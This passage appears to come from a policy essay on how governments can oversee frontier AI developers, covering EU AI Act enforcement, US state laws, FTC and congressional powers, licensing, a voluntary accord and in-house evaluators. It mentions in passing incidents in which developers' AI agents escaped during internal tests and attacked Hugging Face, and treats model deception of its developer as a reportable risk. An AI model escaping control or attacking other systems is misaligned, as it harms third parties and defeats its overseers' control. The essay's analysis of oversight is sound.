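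The European Commission usually begins by asking the developer for information. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model. *Article 93* of the Act then allows it to ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine. *Article 101* also allows fines for breaking the Act's rules, withholding information, giving misleading answers or denying access to a model.

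The public learns much less than the Commission does. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that ordinary people cannot use the AI Office's complaints tool to report a breach of the rules for general-purpose models. A developer's employees and contractors can report it anonymously, and companies that build products on its model can file formal complaints. Being the victim of an escaped AI agent, as Hugging Face was, does not by itself give anyone the right to complain.

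### What the maximum fine would cost Meta

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15 per cent of it.

Meta's turnover in 2025 was about $201 billion. In billions of dollars, the most it could have to pay is:

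0.03 × 201 ≈ 6.0

That would cover about 16 days of Meta's capital spending for 2026, at the $140 billion midpoint of its planned range. It is only a third of the $18 billion Meta may have to pay under its August settlement over children's safety.

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend about that much on buildings and equipment every two days. Even so, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

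An order to withdraw a model could hurt a developer far more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data-protection company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. But a withdrawal would also take the model away from European hospitals or ministries that rely on it, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate.

### Questions but no penalties so far

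By late November the Commission had asked AI developers many questions, but it had not announced a fine or restricted a model under its new powers. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

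OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their escaped agents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient (Euronews, summarised in Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). On 6 November the office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

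Those questions came nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The delay is partly excusable because the Commission could not enforce these rules until August. A system in which the regulator learns of an incident from a newspaper is harder to excuse.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore think that an attack during an internal test falls outside it. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that a Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest rules don't apply during internal testing, which is when OpenAI's agents did their damage.

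The legal force of the requests is also uncertain. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the August letters were headed "Simple request for information". Under the Act's procedure for AI systems, as distinct from the models they are built on, a company may ignore a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 101 seems stricter for models because it allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, but nobody has tested it.

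Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which campaigners urge the Commission to go further and use every measure the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. That capacity may matter more than the size of the fines, since a regulator can punish a false declaration only if it can find out that it is false.

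### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

American states have copied parts of the European approach, but with smaller penalties and no power to withdraw a model. The table compares the AI Act with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main public disclosure | Summary of training data | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework |
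| Who can demand answers | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new state office |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The state fines are tiny for the largest companies. Meta's planned capital spending averages about $1 million every four minutes. California's law relies more on the embarrassment and possible lawsuit from the attorney general that a company faces if it ignores its published precautions. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish information about their training data.

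SB 53 covers models before release, because large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But it defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it met another test, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

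Illinois has added the outside inspection that California left out. Its SB 315 requires annual audits, but only from 2028. If the length of security tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, the increase over the 13 months from December 2026 to January 2028 will be:

2^(13/4.7) ≈ 6.8

The first auditors would therefore be examining models that could handle tasks almost seven times as long as today's models can.

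### Investigators, subpoenas and competition cases

A government can also use older laws that do not mention AI. In September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and a company that refuses may have to defend its refusal in court. The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive conduct, which could include a false claim about a model's safety.

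The FTC usually keeps what it collects confidential while an investigation is open. In January 2024 it ordered several companies to explain Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It published a staff report a year later. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive act, but it can impose an order and then seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier privacy order. The agency can also make a company delete a model, as it did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial recognition on users' pictures.

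The FTC has become less independent. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so a company under investigation may hope for help from the White House.

Congress can seek answers more publicly. Democrats won both chambers in November, and from January their committee chairs can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus, wants the House majority to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing", as Miller and colleagues report.

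A bad answer at a televised hearing can damage a company within hours, but forcing an unwilling company to hand over documents can take months. In October 2015 a Senate committee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising website, over sex trafficking. The company refused, the Senate sued, and a judge ordered it to comply ten months after the subpoena. A committee can also ask the Justice Department to prosecute a witness for contempt, but the department answers to the president. Congress cannot fine a company for what a hearing reveals, so it has to pass a law, cut off funding or persuade an agency to act.

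Competition law could give customers other suppliers to choose from, which none of these investigations does directly. The Justice Department sued Google over its dominance in search in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024, and in September 2025 he ordered it to share some data with competitors but let it keep its Chrome browser. One of his reasons for restraint was the rise of ChatGPT, which did not exist when the case began. The FTC lost its case against Meta after about the same length of time.

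Marciniak argues that competition enforcement is necessary but not sufficient. Models that appear to compete may rely on the same cloud provider or chipmaker, so a customer who switches models may still depend on the same company. Even real competition would do little for people who never chose the supplier, such as someone whose benefits office uses its software.

### Orders to supply and orders to stop

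The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers'. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, and its executives could in principle go to prison for up to a year. The act suits a case like Musk's threat to retire Dragon, where the government wants a supplier to keep providing something it already sells. It is much less clear that Defense Secretary Hegseth could have used it to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two prohibitions, because he would have been demanding a product on terms the company had never offered.

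The Defense Production Act also lets the government make companies hand over information. President Biden's October 2023 executive order used it to require developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests to officials, though not to the public. Because the requirement rested on an executive order, a new president could end it alone, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

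Export controls have affected a frontier model faster than any other government power so far. The June order took Fable 5 offline the same day, whereas the EU's questions about the summer's incidents took months. But the public learned almost nothing from the order at the time. The main American export-control statute, passed in 2018, also exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review.

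Soares reports that some members of Congress have proposed requiring AI developers to build a "kill switch" so that they could suspend their models when the models posed a severe risk. The switch would help only if somebody noticed the danger in time. On 13 July, for example, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face.

### Licensing the largest training runs

A government could instead require permission in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how this might develop from simple reporting. Developers would first notify the government of any training run above a threshold of computing power, such as 10²⁶ operations. Later they would have to submit a case that the run was acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do, and eventually they would have to wait for approval. Regulators would also inspect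 data centres for secret training runs and decide whether a finished model was safe enough to release.

Belfield would enforce oversight by barring any company that refused it from accumulating enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. This would hurt the company far more than a $6 billion fine. Inspectors could check for undeclared training runs without seeing what the chips were computing. They would send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply might mean that a chip was busy with an undeclared run.

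Licensing would prevent some harm, but an official could also delay a useful model for years or favour a well-connected company. Belfield expects a light burden because only a few companies carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That now looks optimistic, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Fable 5 in June, though a new release does not always require a completely new training run. The scheme also assumes that progress will keep depending on computing power, and Belfield accepts that it would be much less compelling if better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

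### Treating providers as public utilities

Utility rules limit a company's power to refuse or withdraw a service. An electricity company has to serve customers on published terms and usually cannot disconnect them without notice and a reason. Legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed similar duties for AI, including rules against discriminating between customers and limits on owning businesses at several levels of the industry. A regulator could apply the same idea to satellite internet and forbid a slowdown like the one in October unless a named public official had ordered it.

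Utility rules fit ordinary cloud computing well but dangerous AI models badly, because a utility must serve nearly everyone and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to keep some people out. A regulator could instead approve the criteria for access and hear appeals from rejected applicants, such as the small security firm that lost out to CrowdStrike, without requiring the developer to serve them all. Utility commissions often take months to decide a case, so they would need an emergency procedure for a hospital or an army that had just lost its service.

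### A public project for frontier AI

Governments could also build frontier models themselves or take over the companies that do. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Belfield prefers a partnership between companies and the governments of the United States and its allies, with training runs concentrated at a few highly secure sites. He argues this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or by one state.

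Cost is an obvious obstacle to a public project. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending in 2026 equal to between 72 and 74 per cent of what the United States spent on its armed forces in 2024. A public project would need less, since much of that spending serves ordinary cloud customers, but it would still be among the most expensive things a government had ever built.

Public ownership would let officials command the project directly, but everyone else might know less about it than they do now. Harry Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he rose from vice president to president. A secret state laboratory would also lack the customers who try a commercial developer's models and the competitors who look for its mistakes. Bringing in allied governments would create some rivals inside the project, though they might all agree to keep the same secrets.

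### The White House Accord

Some public checks are voluntary, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the event but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

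Each company that signed the accord promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor would each check that these controls worked and report to a committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies choose their own auditors and that the accord sets no common testing method.

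At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. If they meet these deadlines, they will have auditors about a year before Illinois law requires them.

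The accord does not require the auditors to publish anything, so the public may learn only that an audit took place. Board committees also differ in how much they can do about a bad report. For example, Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and SpaceX's board cannot dismiss him.

A company that withdraws from the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) contains no sanction and no procedure for leaving. A signatory could announce its departure and dismiss its auditor the same day, though it would risk some bad publicity and perhaps the loss of cautious customers. If it secretly stopped complying but kept advertising its membership, however, the FTC might treat that as deception.

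The government might still punish a company that left, as the Pentagon punished Anthropic, but the accord would not limit the punishment. Other signatories would also have a reason to leave, because each would be paying for precautions that a competitor had dropped. The accord mentions that its terms could one day become law, which would be the most reliable way to keep companies from leaving.

### Evaluators inside the companies

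In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who are present every day can notice a problem before release, which a regulator working from documents is unlikely to do.

METR's recent inspection work inside Anthropic produced the best outside estimate so far of how fast the company was improving its models, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

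American bank supervisors keep examiners inside the largest banks under a law that stops the banks from sending them away. An AI company that has only promised evaluators access can end it whenever it likes. Its contract with them could discourage this by letting them announce that they had lost access and explain why. Otherwise the company could withdraw access quietly, and outsiders might take the evaluators' silence for approval.

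Legal authority doesn't guarantee that examiners will be tough. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed in 2012, had secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs. Examiners who work in a company's offices for years may come to see problems as the company does. Rotating them between companies would reduce the danger, though each new team would need time to learn how its company works.

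### Whether stronger powers would only strengthen the president

Taking power away from companies may just give unaccountable power to the executive. In both the June order and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, officials acted within days and explained themselves later. A president who could license every training run, or who owned the leading laboratory, would have many more ways to reward friends and punish critics. He would also control the AI that could replace officials who might refuse his orders.

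Trump has been bringing AI policy under closer central control. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. That job needs openness, so the head of the intelligence services is an odd choice for it.

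The Justice Department has its own task force, which prosecutors may have to notify before opening an investigation involving AI and again before seeking charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This could stop two offices from pursuing the same case. It also gives political appointees an early chance to hold back a case against a favoured company. There is no public evidence that they have done so, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell.

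These are good reasons to limit public powers, but leaving control with companies would not avoid the problem. A president can secretly pressure a private supplier, as the confusion over Starshield showed. When a law is published, people can at least see what officials may do.

### Legislatures, courts and divided oversight

The oldest safeguard is to require that officials get their powers from the legislature. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, mainly because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A law on AI emergencies could let officials suspend a model for, say, 14 days and then require a judge's approval to continue. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under that rule the government would have had to justify them to a court.

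Courts can also protect companies from arbitrary penalties. Before the European Commission fines a developer under the AI Act, it must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. American export controls give companies much weaker protection. But a right to go to court mostly helps the company, and does little for people affected by a model if they can't see the evidence or show that they have grounds to sue.

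Lawmakers can also divide oversight so that no single office controls both the technology and the investigation of its misuse. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues draw on the separation of powers and federalism to propose checks among the state, companies, the public and certain AI systems, which they treat as actors in society. Dividing oversight is worthwhile even if one rejects the idea of AI as an actor. Someone who loses a benefit needs to be able to hold a person or an organisation responsible, and calling the software an actor could make that harder. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their argument to liberal democracies with market economies, so it offers little guidance for China.

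One agency might license models, another investigate incidents, and a legislative committee with its own technical staff review the work of both. Dividing the work this way would slow decisions, and each body might blame the others when something went wrong. It would make sense to let one office order a short suspension and require several to agree before it became permanent.

Governments could also divide oversight between countries. Belfield proposes an international agency that would check whether national regulators were doing their jobs, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The open letter to EU leaders supports a Canadian proposal for an international board on AI. Either body could help countries that depend on American models but have no authority over their developers, if the United States agreed to take part.

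Power over AI developers is already partly divided between the federal government and the states, since California and New York can sue a developer that the federal government prefers to leave alone. The federal government is trying to reduce this division. A task force was set up in January to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department's new task force has taken over its work.
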